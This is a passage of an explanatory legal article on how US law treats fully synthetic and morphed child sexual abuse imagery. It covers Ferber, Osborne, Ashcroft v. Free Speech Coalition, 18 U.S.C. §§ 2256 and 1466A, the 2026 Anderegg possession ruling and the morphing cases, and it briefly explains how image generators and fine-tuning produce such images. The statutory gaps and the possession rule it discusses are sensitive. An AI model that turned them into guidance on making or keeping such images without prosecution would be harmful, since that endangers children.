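# Fully synthetic and morphed child sexual abuse imagery in law, and what the distinction means for image generators

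## The kinds of image and the rules that apply to them

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that depicts the sexual abuse of a child, and the most widely accepted international definition of a child is a person under eighteen. American statutes still use the older term "child pornography", but the Justice Department and several federal appeals courts now prefer CSAM, which they consider a more accurate description of what the images show. For most of the history of these laws, the images were photographs and films of real children. An image generator is a trained model, with the software or service around it, that makes or edits pictures on request, and the best now produce pictures that an ordinary viewer takes for photographs. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), which also covers non-consensual intimate imagery of adults (NCII),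 cites a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse imagery online. The report found that AI-generated abuse videos rose by 26,385% between 2024 and 2025.

Two sexual images of children can look alike but have different legal status because one shows a real child and the other does not. In the United States, keeping a photograph of real abuse at home is a crime. But a federal appeals court held in August 2026, in the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, that the Constitution may protect keeping a generated image at home if it depicts no actual child, even if the image is obscene. By contrast, the law of England and Wales classifies images mainly by how much they look like photographs.

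### Three kinds of image

A photograph or film of real abuse records something that happened to a child. A morphed image shows a real child in a sexual scene that never took place. Someone makes it by altering an innocent picture of the child or by using the child's likeness. A fully synthetic image shows no real child. It may be a drawing, computer graphics or the output of an image generator, and American courts usually call it "virtual".

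These definitions depend on where an image came from, which a viewer often cannot tell. They can also overlap. If someone pastes one child's face onto a photograph of another child's abuse, the result is both a morphed image of the first child and a record of the second child's abuse, and the two children have different complaints.

### Obscenity, and what a person may keep at home

American constitutional law treats pictures as speech. Under the First Amendment, the government can generally ban speech because of its content only if it has a compelling interest and uses narrowly drawn means to pursue it, a test called strict scrutiny. A few categories of speech fall outside this protection, including obscenity and CSAM, and the Supreme Court has given these two separate tests and justifications.

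The test for obscenity comes from Miller v. California (1973). The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided Anderegg's case, set it out in the opinion available as Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). A work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- the average person, applying the standards of the community today, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the "prurient interest", which roughly means a shameful or morbid interest in sex;
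- it depicts sexual conduct, of a kind that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way;
- taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

As Mai and colleagues point out, the criteria require a judgement about context, so the same picture could be obscene in one publication and lawful in a medical textbook.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided Stanley v. Georgia in 1969, four years before Miller. Officers searching a man's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found films that they judged obscene, and he was convicted under a Georgia law against knowingly possessing obscene matter. The Court reversed the conviction, although it assumed that the films were obscene.

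Georgia offered several justifications for its law, and prosecutors still use versions of them. It claimed that it could protect its citizens' minds as it protects their bodies. The Court answered that the government has no power to control what people think, and that the books and films they enjoy alone at home are not its concern. Georgia also argued that obscene material may lead to deviant behaviour and sexual violence. The Court saw little evidence for this and added that, given what was then known, a state could no more ban possession for that reason than it could ban chemistry books because a reader might distil spirits at home. Finally, Georgia argued that it needed the possession offence because intent to distribute is hard to prove. The Court doubted this and held that, even if it were true, making other laws easier to enforce could not justify limiting so basic a right.

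The right is narrow. States kept their broad power over the distribution of obscene matter, since distribution may expose children or unwilling adults to it. Later decisions, which the opinion at Law.co collects, refused to extend Stanley to importing obscene material, even for private use, or to carrying it across state lines. They also held that nobody has a matching right to receive it from a seller. The result is a little strange, because a person may keep at home what others may not lawfully sell to him. A footnote in Stanley also left open the possibility that compelling reasons might override the right to possess other kinds of material.

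### CSAM as a separate category

*New York v. Ferber* (1982), which the First Amendment Encyclopedia calls the "foundational decision" on CSAM, concerned a New York law against using a child under sixteen in a sexual "performance", which covered plays, films, photographs and dances. The defendant had sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court held that the law was too broad because it was not confined to obscenity and could reach medical books and educational material. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that CSAM has its own test, separate from Miller's, and that the First Amendment does not protect it whether or not it is obscene.

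The Court gave five reasons. Protecting children from sexual exploitation is a government objective "of surpassing importance". Distributing the images is closely tied to the abuse, because they are a permanent record of it and their circulation adds to the harm to the child. Advertising and selling the images gives people an economic motive to produce them. The value of such performances and photographs is "exceedingly modest, if not de minimis". And denying this material First Amendment protection was consistent with how the Court had treated other categories of speech.

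Prosecutors no longer had to show that a work as a whole appealed to prurient interest or offended community standards, and a defendant could not use the work's serious value as a defense.

Some of the five reasons depend on a real child more than others. The reasons about recording abuse and trading in it require a child in front of a camera, whereas the judgment that the images have little value could apply equally to a drawing. Both films in Ferber showed real boys, so the Court did not need to say which reasons were essential. It had to do so twenty years later, in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), where it held that the First Amendment protects fully synthetic images that are not obscene.

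Ferber dealt with sale and left open whether Stanley's protection of the home extended to CSAM. The Court took up that question in Osborne v. Ohio (1990). Police with a valid warrant had found four photographs in Osborne's home that, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, showed one or more nude boys in sexually provocative poses. Ohio made it a crime to possess or view material showing a minor in a state of nudity, unless the minor was the person's own child or ward. Osborne argued that Stanley protected him.

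The U.S. Supreme Court replied that Stanley "should not be read too broadly" and upheld the state's power to punish possession at home. It distinguished Ohio's law, which aimed to protect the children in the pictures by destroying the market for such images, from Georgia's, which aimed to protect the viewer from himself. The Court thought it reasonable to believe that punishing possession and viewing would reduce demand and therefore production, and it would not fault a state for attacking the trade at every level of the distribution chain. It added that the images permanently record the victim's abuse, and that evidence suggested offenders use them to seduce other children.

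The market and the record of abuse both assume that a real child was photographed. The last ground does not, because an offender trying to persuade a child that sexual contact is normal could show a picture of anybody, including a child who does not exist. Osborne's photographs were of real boys, so the case did not test whether this ground alone could support a ban, and much of the later argument about synthetic images is about that question. Osborne lost on the principle but won a new trial, because the trial judge had not told the jury that it must find a lewd exhibition, an element that Ohio's supreme court had read into the statute.

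### The federal provisions today

Before 1996, the federal definition covered only images made with actual minors. That year, Congress extended it to morphed images and to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" wording in 2002. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which narrowed that wording and created a separate offence for obscene depictions. The definitions are now in 18 U.S.C. § 2256 (*Definitions for chapter*), and the obscenity offence is in 18 U.S.C. § 1466A (*Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*).

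| Provision | Core wording | Must a real child be involved? | Must the image be obscene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 2256(8)(A) | Production "involves the use of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct" | Yes | No |
| § 2256(8)(B) | A digital or computer image that "is, or is indistinguishable from, that of a minor" engaging in such conduct | Not on the wording alone | No |
| § 2256(8)(C) | An image "created, adapted, or modified to appear that an identifiable minor is engaging" in such conduct | Yes, and the child must be recognisable | No |
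| § 1466A(a)(1), (b)(1) | "a visual depiction of any kind" that "depicts a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct" and "is obscene" | No | Yes |

The rows roughly follow the three kinds of image. Paragraph (A) is the law of Ferber and Osborne. Paragraph (C) covers morphed images of an identifiable minor, roughly a real person whom a viewer could recognise. Fully synthetic images fall between (B) and section 1466A, where the fit is poor.

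Under paragraph (B), an image is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary person viewing it would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Paragraph (B) also uses a narrower definition of sexually explicit conduct than the one for photographs of real abuse, with more weight on whether the depiction is "graphic" or "lascivious". A photorealistic output from an image generator can meet all of these conditions. But paragraph (B) does not require obscenity, and Mai and colleagues read the 2002 decision as protecting purely synthetic imagery unless it is obscene or depicts an identifiable child. On that reading, a prosecutor who relied on (B) alone would have a weak case against an image that depicts no identifiable child.

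Section 1466A avoids the difficulty because its first branch requires the image to be obscene. The section applies to drawings and cartoons as well as realistic images, and it expressly does not require that the child exist. Anderegg's prosecutors used it. A second branch, which receives less attention, covers an image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in certain graphic sexual acts, if the image lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. This branch borrows the third part of the Miller test without the other two, and it keeps the phrase that Congress removed from section 2256 after the Supreme Court ruled against it. The section gives a defence to someone who possessed fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

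These provisions may change again. In December 2025 the U.S. Senate passed the *ENFORCE Act*, which would amend section 2252A, one of the main offences built on these definitions. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025) describes the aim as ensuring that people who use generative AI to create or distribute CSAM and obscenity face the same penalties as those who deal in other forms.

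### What an image generator does

Developers train an image generator on a very large collection of pictures, usually with captions. In the most common design, a diffusion model, the training software adds random noise to the pictures and the model learns to remove it, using the captions as a guide. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that come to encode what things look like and which words go with them. The finished model is a file of these numbers rather than a collection of pictures, although models sometimes memorise individual pictures, especially ones that occur many times in the training data.

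Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to specialise it in, say, a style of drawing or a particular person's face. One popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), stores the changes in an add-on file that people can share without the original model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can see little of what others do with it.

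People mainly use the finished model either to change a photograph they supply or to compose a picture from a typed description. Mai and colleagues divide the editing techniques into face swaps, which transfer one person's face to another image; inpainting, which fills in a selected region; and style transfer, which redraws the whole picture in a different manner. These techniques are common and mostly innocent, and they all begin with an existing image of a real person, whereas generation from text may involve no real person. The techniques therefore "map unevenly onto existing laws", as Mai and colleagues put it.

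Part of the trouble is that the categories are old. When Congress wrote the first versions of paragraphs (B) and (C) in 1996, someone who wanted a false image either altered a photograph, with scissors or with a scanner and software, or built a figure from scratch with computer graphics. Either way, it was clear whether a real child was in the picture. The Supreme Court still relied on this contrast in 2002, when it described morphing as the "more common and lower tech" method.

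The phrase "adapted, or modified" describes editing by a generator well, but the rules are harder to apply when software redraws a photograph of a real child as a sexual cartoon. Paragraph (B) does not apply, because the definition of "indistinguishable" excludes cartoons. Paragraph (C) has no such exclusion, so if the cartoon is not obscene, the child's protection depends on how recognisable the child remains, which is a matter of degree.

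Images generated from text are even harder to classify. The computer graphics that the Court had in mind in 2002 were made without using any actual child. A generator doesn't need a child in front of a camera either, but its model learned from photographs of many real people, sometimes including victims of abuse, and it may reproduce a face more or less closely. If someone has fine-tuned the model on pictures of a particular child, a later text prompt can produce that child's likeness, although nobody has altered a photograph in the ordinary sense. Such a picture is made much like a fully synthetic image but affects the child as a morphed one does, and the word "created" in paragraph (C) is probably broad enough to cover it.

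Generators also change who takes part in making and obtaining an image. A person who made a composite with scissors did all the work alone. A generated image may involve the developer of a base model, a stranger who fine-tuned it, a website that hosts the add-on file and the user who typed the request, and possibly no single component would produce abuse images without the others. Mai and colleagues read federal CSAM law as covering images but not auxiliary acts such as writing instructions for making them. The user of a home computer also no longer needs a seller or a courier, which matters because obscenity law since Stanley has left the home alone and concentrated on the traffic outside it. Section 1466A has a separate production offence, however, and the trial court in Anderegg's case let that charge stand.

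Generative models have made the legal meaning of "image" less settled. The U.S. Code's definition of a visual depiction includes any data "capable of conversion into a visual image", which prevents a defendant from arguing that a file on a disk is only a string of digits. An ordinary image file converts to exactly one picture, but a model's parameters can produce an unlimited number, nearly all of which nobody has seen. Mai and colleagues treat it as an open technical question whether a specific training image can be recovered from the parameters reliably enough for the definition to apply.

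## The view that only harm to a real child removes protection

In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck down two parts of the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996. American courts have since worked from the principle that, obscenity aside, the government may ban a sexual image of a child only if making or circulating it harms a real child. The government may not ban the image for its subject alone, or for what a viewer might think or later do. On this view, the decision follows from the reasoning in Ferber. The Court let New York ban non-obscene films in that case because of what had happened to the boys in them, so the reason for a ban is absent when nothing has happened to a real child.

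### What the 1996 Act covered

The Act banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor, however the image was made. A first conviction carried up to fifteen years in prison for distribution and up to five for possession. Congress gave three main reasons for the ban. An adult might show such pictures to a reluctant child to suggest that other children enjoyed sexual activity. The pictures might also strengthen the desires of people already attracted to children. And as software improved, prosecutors would find it harder to prove that a picture showed a real child. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that the first two harms come from an image's content, not from how it was made.

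The Free Speech Coalition, a California trade association for adult-entertainment businesses, challenged the Act together with the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and an erotic photographer. The association said its members used no minors in their work but feared the Act might still cover some of it. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the challengers, but four other federal appeals courts upheld the Act.

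The challengers mainly argued that the Act was overbroad. A court may strike down a law as overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech, even if many of its applications would be valid. So the Court had to judge everything the Act covered, not just realistic computer-made images of abuse.

Justice Kennedy wrote for five of the nine justices and focused on the other parts of the Act. Read literally, the Act covered a Renaissance painting of a scene from mythology and a Hollywood film in which an adult actor played a sixteen-year-old in a sex scene. Kennedy discussed *Romeo and Juliet*, whose heroine is thirteen, and two recent Academy Award winners, *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. Anyone who owned such a film could be severely punished for a single explicit scene, whatever the merit of the rest, whereas obscenity law requires a jury to consider the work as a whole.

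### How the Court read Ferber

The Act did not require obscenity, so the government had to rely on Ferber. That case gave five reasons, and the Court now treated two of them as the ones that tied the images to the abuse. The first was that the images are a lasting record of the abuse, and the Court compared each circulation of them to a new printing of a libel. The second was the economic motive for producing them. The Court wrote that an image made without a real child "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

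The government replied that CSAM is rarely valuable speech, whether or not a real child is in it. The Court answered that Ferber had never held such material worthless by definition. Ferber had accepted that some works might have real value, and had said their makers could use an adult who looked younger or simulate the scene. The 1996 Act banned both alternatives, so the government was relying on Ferber to defend a law that removed part of the basis for Ferber's holding.

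This reading of Ferber is hard to refute. It is less clear how much it helps someone who generates realistic pictures of small children being abused, since Ferber offered its alternatives to using real children to people with a literary or artistic purpose. The Court would reply that the Miller test already separates such pictures from literary or artistic work, because a prosecutor can show that they are obscene.

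### The government's four other arguments

Osborne had left open whether the use of images to seduce children could justify a ban on its own, and the Court now held that it could not. Cartoons, video games and candy can also be used to seduce children, and nobody would ban them for that reason. The state may punish adults who abuse children or give them unsuitable material, but it may not deny material to all adults because some would misuse it. The Court read Osborne as a case about the children in the photographs.

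The government also argued that the images whet the appetites of people attracted to children and encourage them to offend. The Court replied that a mere tendency to encourage crime does not justify banning speech, and it quoted Stanley on the government's lack of power over private thoughts. It found only a remote connection between the images and any later abuse, but it left room for the argument if the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection", a phrase that became important again in 2026.

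The government's third argument was that virtual images support the trade in real ones if people trade the two together. The Court called this "somewhat implausible". It reasoned that if the two were interchangeable, virtual images would drive out real ones, because few producers would risk prison for abusing a child when a computer could supply the same product. This is a good answer if buyers care only about how an image looks, but a weaker one if some want an image because it records real abuse. Those buyers would not accept a substitute, however, which makes it harder to argue that the two kinds of image belong to one market.

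The government's last argument was that experts might be unable to tell whether a picture showed a real child, so a guilty defendant could claim that a computer had made it. Its solution was to ban both real and computer-made images. The Court said that this "turns the First Amendment upside down", because it would suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. Constitutional law instead accepts that some unprotected speech will go unpunished so that protected speech is not silenced.

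As a fallback, the government relied on the Act's affirmative defence, which some defendants could raise if they could prove that they had used only adults. The Court saw serious difficulties in making a speaker prove, on pain of a felony conviction, that his speech was lawful, especially if he had not made the work and could not identify the actors. It did not decide whether a better defence could save such a law, because this one was unavailable to people charged only with possession and to people who had made their images by computer without using actors.

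The Court also struck down a provision on pandering (promoting material as CSAM). It covered any sexually explicit image that someone had advertised in a way that "conveys the impression" that it showed a minor. A film with no young actors could become contraband because of misleading packaging, and it remained contraband even if a later owner knew the packaging was wrong.

The justices did not rule on morphing. The challengers had not contested that provision, as the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* pointed out on the day of the decision. Kennedy remarked only that morphed images affect real children, which makes them closer to the films in Ferber than wholly invented images are. Appeals courts have since disagreed about what follows from this remark, and Judge Costa wrote for the Fifth Circuit in 2020 that morphed images fall between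 the real and virtual categories.

### The justices who expected better technology

Four justices declined to join Kennedy's opinion, and all of them considered where computer graphics might lead. Justice Thomas voted to strike the provisions down but regarded the argument about proof as the government's best. The government had shown that defendants claimed their images were computer-generated, but it could not name one who had been acquitted on that basis. Thomas added that if technology developed until the government could no longer prove that certain images showed real children, it might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful images, perhaps with a more complete defence. He did not want the Court to rule that out in advance.

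In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, O'Connor (2002) would have upheld the ban on pornography made wholly by computer, as would Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia. The majority had considered this material together with pornography with adults who look young. O'Connor treated the two separately and agreed with the majority that the ban on pornography with young-looking adults was unconstitutional. The RCFP, an American press-freedom organisation, counted seven votes to two on that point.

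O'Connor accepted more of the majority's reasoning than her vote suggests. She agreed that Ferber did not support the ban, and that the link between such images and actual abuse was too weak to place them outside the First Amendment altogether. But a ban on protected speech can survive strict scrutiny, and she thought this one did. She worried most that people who possessed images of real abuse would escape conviction by claiming the images were computer-generated. She conceded that perhaps no defendant had yet succeeded with this tactic, but she thought Congress did not have to wait for the harm to occur. Images that campaigners had submitted to the Court closely resembled real people, as did the characters in a recent computer-animated film, *Final Fantasy*. To keep the ban narrow, she would have read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from", which excludes cartoons and statues.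 She also noted that the challengers had given no example of a wholly computer-generated work with serious value that the ban would cover.

O'Connor and Thomas therefore disagreed mainly about how much evidence the government needed before restricting lawful images. Thomas wanted it to show failed prosecutions, while O'Connor was willing to let Congress act on a reasonable prediction. Rehnquist, dissenting, would have deferred to Congress's finding that technology would soon make the laws against real CSAM almost impossible to enforce. He also doubted that the Act had deterred legitimate film-makers, because studios had made both of the prize-winning films Kennedy cited after it took effect in 1996.

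### Congress's reply in 2003

Among other fixes, the PROTECT Act of 2003 replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable", close to the wording O'Connor had proposed. This excluded the paintings and most of the hard cases that had troubled Kennedy. But only three justices had thought such wording would make a ban on computer-made images constitutional. The majority's central objection was that nobody had used a child to make the images, and that applies to realistic images as much as to crude ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* accordingly described the Act as again banning some images that are not obscene.

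Congress also rewrote the affirmative defence. According to the amendment notes on GovInfo, the earlier version required a defendant to prove that he had used real adults and had not promoted the material as showing minors. Under the present text, in OpenJurist's *18 USC 2252A*, the defendant may prove either that every person in the image was an adult at the time or that nobody used "any actual minor or minors" to produce it. The defence now also applies to possession. These changes close both gaps the Court identified in 2002.

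For a fully synthetic image, the defence leads to much the same result as the constitutional rule, but it shifts the burden of proof to the defendant. A person who generated a picture on his own computer may have files showing how he made it, but someone who downloaded the same picture from a stranger has no such record. Kennedy described this difficulty with films and actors. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the new defence is enough to make the ban on "indistinguishable" images constitutional.

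The statute bars the defence that no actual minor was used in any prosecution that involves an image of an identifiable minor under section 2256(8)(C), which covers morphing cases. Congress treated the use of the child's likeness as enough, so a defendant who put a child's face on an adult's body cannot rely on the argument that he "used" no minor because none took part in the sexual conduct.

Prosecutors could still use the obscenity offence in section 1466A, the safer charge for a fully synthetic image. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, the legal scholar Pfefferkorn likewise reads the First Amendment as protecting virtual images unless they are obscene.

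### Offers and obscenity convictions

Two lines of cases after 2003 show how much the government can still punish without proving that a real child is in the picture.

Congress rewrote the pandering offence so that it punishes the person who makes the offer and no longer makes the material illegal for later owners. Under Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015), the offer must concern material, or "purported material", that contains either an obscene depiction of a minor or a depiction of an actual minor. The Supreme Court upheld this offence in United States v. Williams (2008) because the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions. The offence applies even if the images do not exist. A person who advertises a generated picture as a photograph of real abuse therefore commits this offence, even if the picture is lawful to own, but not if they offer it as synthetic and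 it is not obscene. The Court also repeated its 2002 principle that the reason for restricting CSAM does not apply to material made without children.

The other line of cases consists of obscenity prosecutions. Dwight Whorley used a public computer in a Virginia employment office to receive obscene Japanese cartoons of children, and the Fourth Circuit upheld his convictions in 2008. He relied on Stanley, but the court held that Stanley does not prevent the government from regulating the channels of commerce, which include the internet. The Eighth Circuit has also upheld obscenity convictions, in United States v. Buie and, in 2025, in United States v. Seaton. Defendants in such cases cannot rely directly on Free Speech Coalition, because it concerned images that were not obscene. It remained uncertain whether the government could punish a person merely for having an obscene virtual image at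 home.

In August 2024, California legislators were considering a ban on possessing AI-generated images of this kind, limited to obscene ones to satisfy the First Amendment. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* objected that the limit did not help, since Stanley protects the possession of obscene material too.

### United States v. Anderegg

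In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram message to the CyberTipline, the national system for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation. A user had apparently sent a minor images that looked computer-generated and said he made them with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Investigators traced the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer who had worked with AI models, and searched his home and devices. According to the government, he had made hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children on his laptop.

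Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg under section 1466A and related provisions with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under sixteen. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed before trial. The Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal on August 25 in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026).

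The appeal was narrow. Anderegg challenged the possession offence only as applied to the facts of his own case. The government also conceded that the images in the charges did not show an actual child and that nobody could link them to one. Ferber and Osborne were therefore not direct authority, and the court did not have to decide what would happen if a generator had reproduced a real child's face.

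The court first assumed that obscene virtual images were like any other obscene material, and asked whether Stanley would then protect Anderegg. The government gave two reasons why it would not. One was that the offence includes a link to interstate commerce, which prosecutors planned to prove by showing that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Later Supreme Court decisions narrowed Stanley in cases about commerce, but Lee pointed out that each involved someone who had imported, transported or distributed the material. The government admitted at oral argument that for this charge it would rely solely on possession in the home. Most federal crimes include some link to commerce because Congress needs one to legislate, and the link usually has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. The trial judge had also said that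 the films in Stanley's house had almost certainly crossed state lines.

This seems right. Nearly every computer contains parts from another state. If that link were enough, the federal government could punish almost anyone for keeping obscene files at home, and Stanley would protect little more than what a person had made from local materials.

The government also argued that Stanley concerned only adult pornography. It relied on the Supreme Court's statement in Williams that the government may not criminalize mere possession of obscene material "involving adults". The Seventh Circuit read those words as shorthand for the contrast between obscenity and CSAM, not as a new limit on Stanley, whose reasoning depended on the home rather than on what the films showed. This was the more debatable step, because the sentence in Williams can be read either way and the Supreme Court had never had to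 decide how Stanley applies to an obscene picture of a child who does not exist.

The court then asked whether obscene virtual images should be an exception to Stanley, as images of real children are under Osborne. The government argued that protecting children was one of the "compelling reasons" that Stanley had left room for. It gave four ways the ban would protect them, all of which resembled arguments from 2002.

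The government argued that offenders may use the images to groom children. The court accepted that abusers do use obscene images for this purpose, and that realistic ones might be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games Kennedy had mentioned. But the Supreme Court had rejected the argument, and a lower court could not reopen it. The government also argued that the images may make sex with children seem normal to viewers. The Supreme Court had left room for stronger evidence on this point, so the judges compared the government's brief with the one it had filed in 2001. They found that the government was making the same claims with no more support. Their own short review of research on offending was inconclusive.

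The court rejected the market argument for the reason the Supreme Court gave in 2002. The government also argued that generated images had become so realistic that people with images of actual children might escape conviction, and that investigators might waste time searching for children who do not exist. The court had "some misgivings" about applying the 2002 decision to the new technology, but it considered this the same argument the Supreme Court had already addressed and held that it had to follow the precedent. It cited Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, a 2025 case about age checks on pornographic websites, in which the Supreme Court said that technological change does not by itself deprive a decision of its authority.

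This reasoning has a gap, because the Supreme Court was discussing images that were not obscene in 2002, and some of its answers relied on that. It said that the government may not ban speech "fit for adults" to protect children, or suppress lawful speech to reach unlawful speech. Obscene images are not protected speech in the ordinary sense, and the government pointed out that section 1466A, unlike the 1996 Act, is limited to them. The Seventh Circuit answered that the government's justifications were still the ones the Supreme Court had rejected.

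Stanley provides most of the missing support for this view. The decision made it lawful to possess obscene material at home, and the Court rejected Georgia's arguments about easier enforcement and sexual violence. Stanley applies least well to the grooming argument, because Georgia was not concerned with a man who shows his films to a child. But a man who does so has gone beyond possession, and the government charged Anderegg separately for that conduct.

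The ruling left the other three charges in place, so Anderegg could still face trial for producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor. Under Osborne, the government can still punish someone for keeping images of real abuse at home.

The remaining right is narrow. A person who has a generated image must have made it or obtained it from somebody, and section 1466A separately punishes production and receipt. The court protected only the act of keeping the image afterwards. This still matters in practice, because investigators who find a file on a laptop can prove that it is there more easily than they can prove who made it or how it arrived. But losing the possession charge may change little in a case like Anderegg's, where the prosecution says the defendant told somebody how he made the images.

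### Calls for the Supreme Court to look again

Judge Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined. He did not doubt the result but asked the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arose. He recalled Thomas's warning that the government might one day be unable to prove that images showed real children, and wrote that, according to some experts, that day may have come. (He also credited O'Connor with the prediction that enforcement would soon be "all but impossible", but that line is from Rehnquist's dissent.) He also mentioned that developers have trained generators on data containing real abuse images, an issue the government had not raised.

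Lee's evidence on enforcement was that reports of AI-generated images take up investigators' time and make real victims harder to identify, and that some offenders may alter photographs of real abuse so that they look computer-generated. These are serious problems, but Thomas had asked for cases in which defendants were acquitted because the government could not prove that a child was real, and Lee did not cite any. Lee acknowledged that the record in Anderegg's case was insufficient to settle these questions.

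Several commentators have called for the law to be reconsidered or clarified. Before the appeal, Wilder (2024) called in *Virtual Vice* for an urgent reassessment of Free Speech Coalition in light of AI-generated images. Two weeks after the ruling, Lyons (2026) argued in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined such images at today's scale, and that this at least justifies reconsidering their reasons. In November, Calvert (2026) wrote in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that Anderegg shows why the Supreme Court needs to clarify obscenity and CSAM law for generated images.

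The Court could respond in two ways. It could narrow Stanley, so that the right to keep obscene material at home does not extend to images of children. Prosecutors would then regain the charge they lost in Anderegg, but the 2002 ruling in Free Speech Coalition would still protect images that are neither obscene nor made by harming a child. Or the Court could reconsider Free Speech Coalition and let the government ban realistic images without proof of obscenity. That would be a much larger change, because a defendant could no longer answer the charge by showing that his work had serious value or that no child was harmed in making it.

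## The view that a recognisable child is a victim of a morphed image

In 2002 the Supreme Court remarked that morphed images affect real children. Three federal appeals courts have since turned that remark into a rule that the First Amendment does not protect a sexual image in which a real child is recognisable, even if nobody abused a child to make it. They reason that the image harms the child's reputation and emotional well-being. A fourth appeals court rejects the rule but has still upheld convictions over morphed images, and some state courts have reversed such convictions.

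The disagreement goes back to Ferber, in which the Court relied on both the abuse itself and the harm that circulation does to a child. A morphed image can harm a child by circulating even though nobody abused her to make it.

### Hotaling and Boland

John Hotaling, the defendant in the Second Circuit's *US v. Hotaling* (2011), put the faces of six girls on sexual pictures of adult women. He got one girl's photographs from a computer he was repairing for her family, and the others from pictures his daughters and their friends had taken. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent or posted the images, but he had sorted some of them into indexed folders, coded them as web pages and labelled them with a web address and the girls' real first names. Hotaling argued that the pictures only recorded his fantasies and had harmed no child. After the trial judge rejected this argument, Hotaling pleaded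 guilty to possession, kept his right to appeal and received seventy-eight months in prison.

The appeals court upheld the conviction. It said the "underlying inquiry" was whether an image affects the interests of an actual minor. The bodies belonged to adults, but the girls were the only recognisable people, and their names strengthened the connection. They risked damage to their reputations and suffered from knowing that an adult they trusted had exploited their pictures and prepared them for distribution.

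Hotaling also objected that he had merely possessed the images. The court replied that the harm begins when someone creates them, and cited the 2002 decision. But the cited passage is about films of real abuse, where making the film is itself the crime. It does not show that a child is harmed as soon as somebody pastes her face onto another picture. The judges were also "especially concerned" about the web coding, which made the images "primed for entry into the distribution chain". They stated their holding broadly, for any sexually explicit image that uses an actual minor's face, but their case was easier than one about a single unlabelled file.

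The Sixth Circuit applied the same reasoning to Dean Boland, a lawyer and technology expert who testified for people charged with CSAM offences. In 2004 he downloaded pictures of two girls, aged five and six, from a stock photography website and altered them into sexual images. He showed the "before" and "after" versions in two Ohio proceedings and a federal trial in Oklahoma to support his claim that a viewer could not know whether such a picture showed an actual minor. FBI agents searched his home. In 2007 he signed a pre-trial diversion agreement with prosecutors, in which he admitted possessing illegal images, and he published an apology in a local bar journal.

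The girls and their guardians then sued him. Federal law allows someone who was a victim of certain sex crimes as a minor, and who suffers a "personal injury" as a result, to recover at least $150,000. The trial judge first ruled for Boland, holding that expert witnesses were exempt. The Sixth Circuit reversed, and the judge then awarded each girl $150,000. The Sixth Circuit affirmed the award in *Doe et al. v. Boland* (2012).

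Judge Sutton compared the injury to defamation, which the law has long treated as a personal injury although it leaves no physical mark. He thought morphed images and images of real abuse cause the same kind of injury in different degrees. He also used Boland's demonstration against him, reasoning that if nobody could tell the altered pictures from real ones, they could do much of the same damage. When Boland objected that the girls had offered no evidence of actual loss, the court answered that Congress had set a minimum award to spare children a hearing about their suffering, which might hurt them again. This is a sensible reason for a fixed sum, but it means nobody tested how much harm these two girls had suffered.

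On the First Amendment, the court relied on the girls' injuries and on the low value of morphed images, which it said are "never necessary to achieve an artistic goal". An artist can get the same visual effect with an adult or an invented child. Boland's pictures are an awkward example because he used them as evidence in court, a more serious purpose than most. The court answered that he could have put one adult's face on another, placed a child in an innocent scene or used virtual children.

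### The objection from United States v. Stevens

Neither court considered how its ruling fitted with United States v. Stevens (2010), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat depictions of animal cruelty as a new category of unprotected speech. The government had argued that such videos have little value and do a good deal of harm. The Court replied that the exceptions to the First Amendment are historic ones, and that it does not create them by "a simple cost-benefit analysis". Ferber seemed to involve just this kind of balancing, but the Court called it a "special case" because the market for CSAM was "intrinsically related" to the abuse of children, and the First Amendment has long not protected speech that is an integral part of a crime.

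If this is the whole explanation of Ferber, a morphed image that combines a child's holiday photograph with a legal picture of adults falls outside the category. The Eighth Circuit reached that conclusion in 2014, although it had upheld a conviction over a morphed image in 2005.

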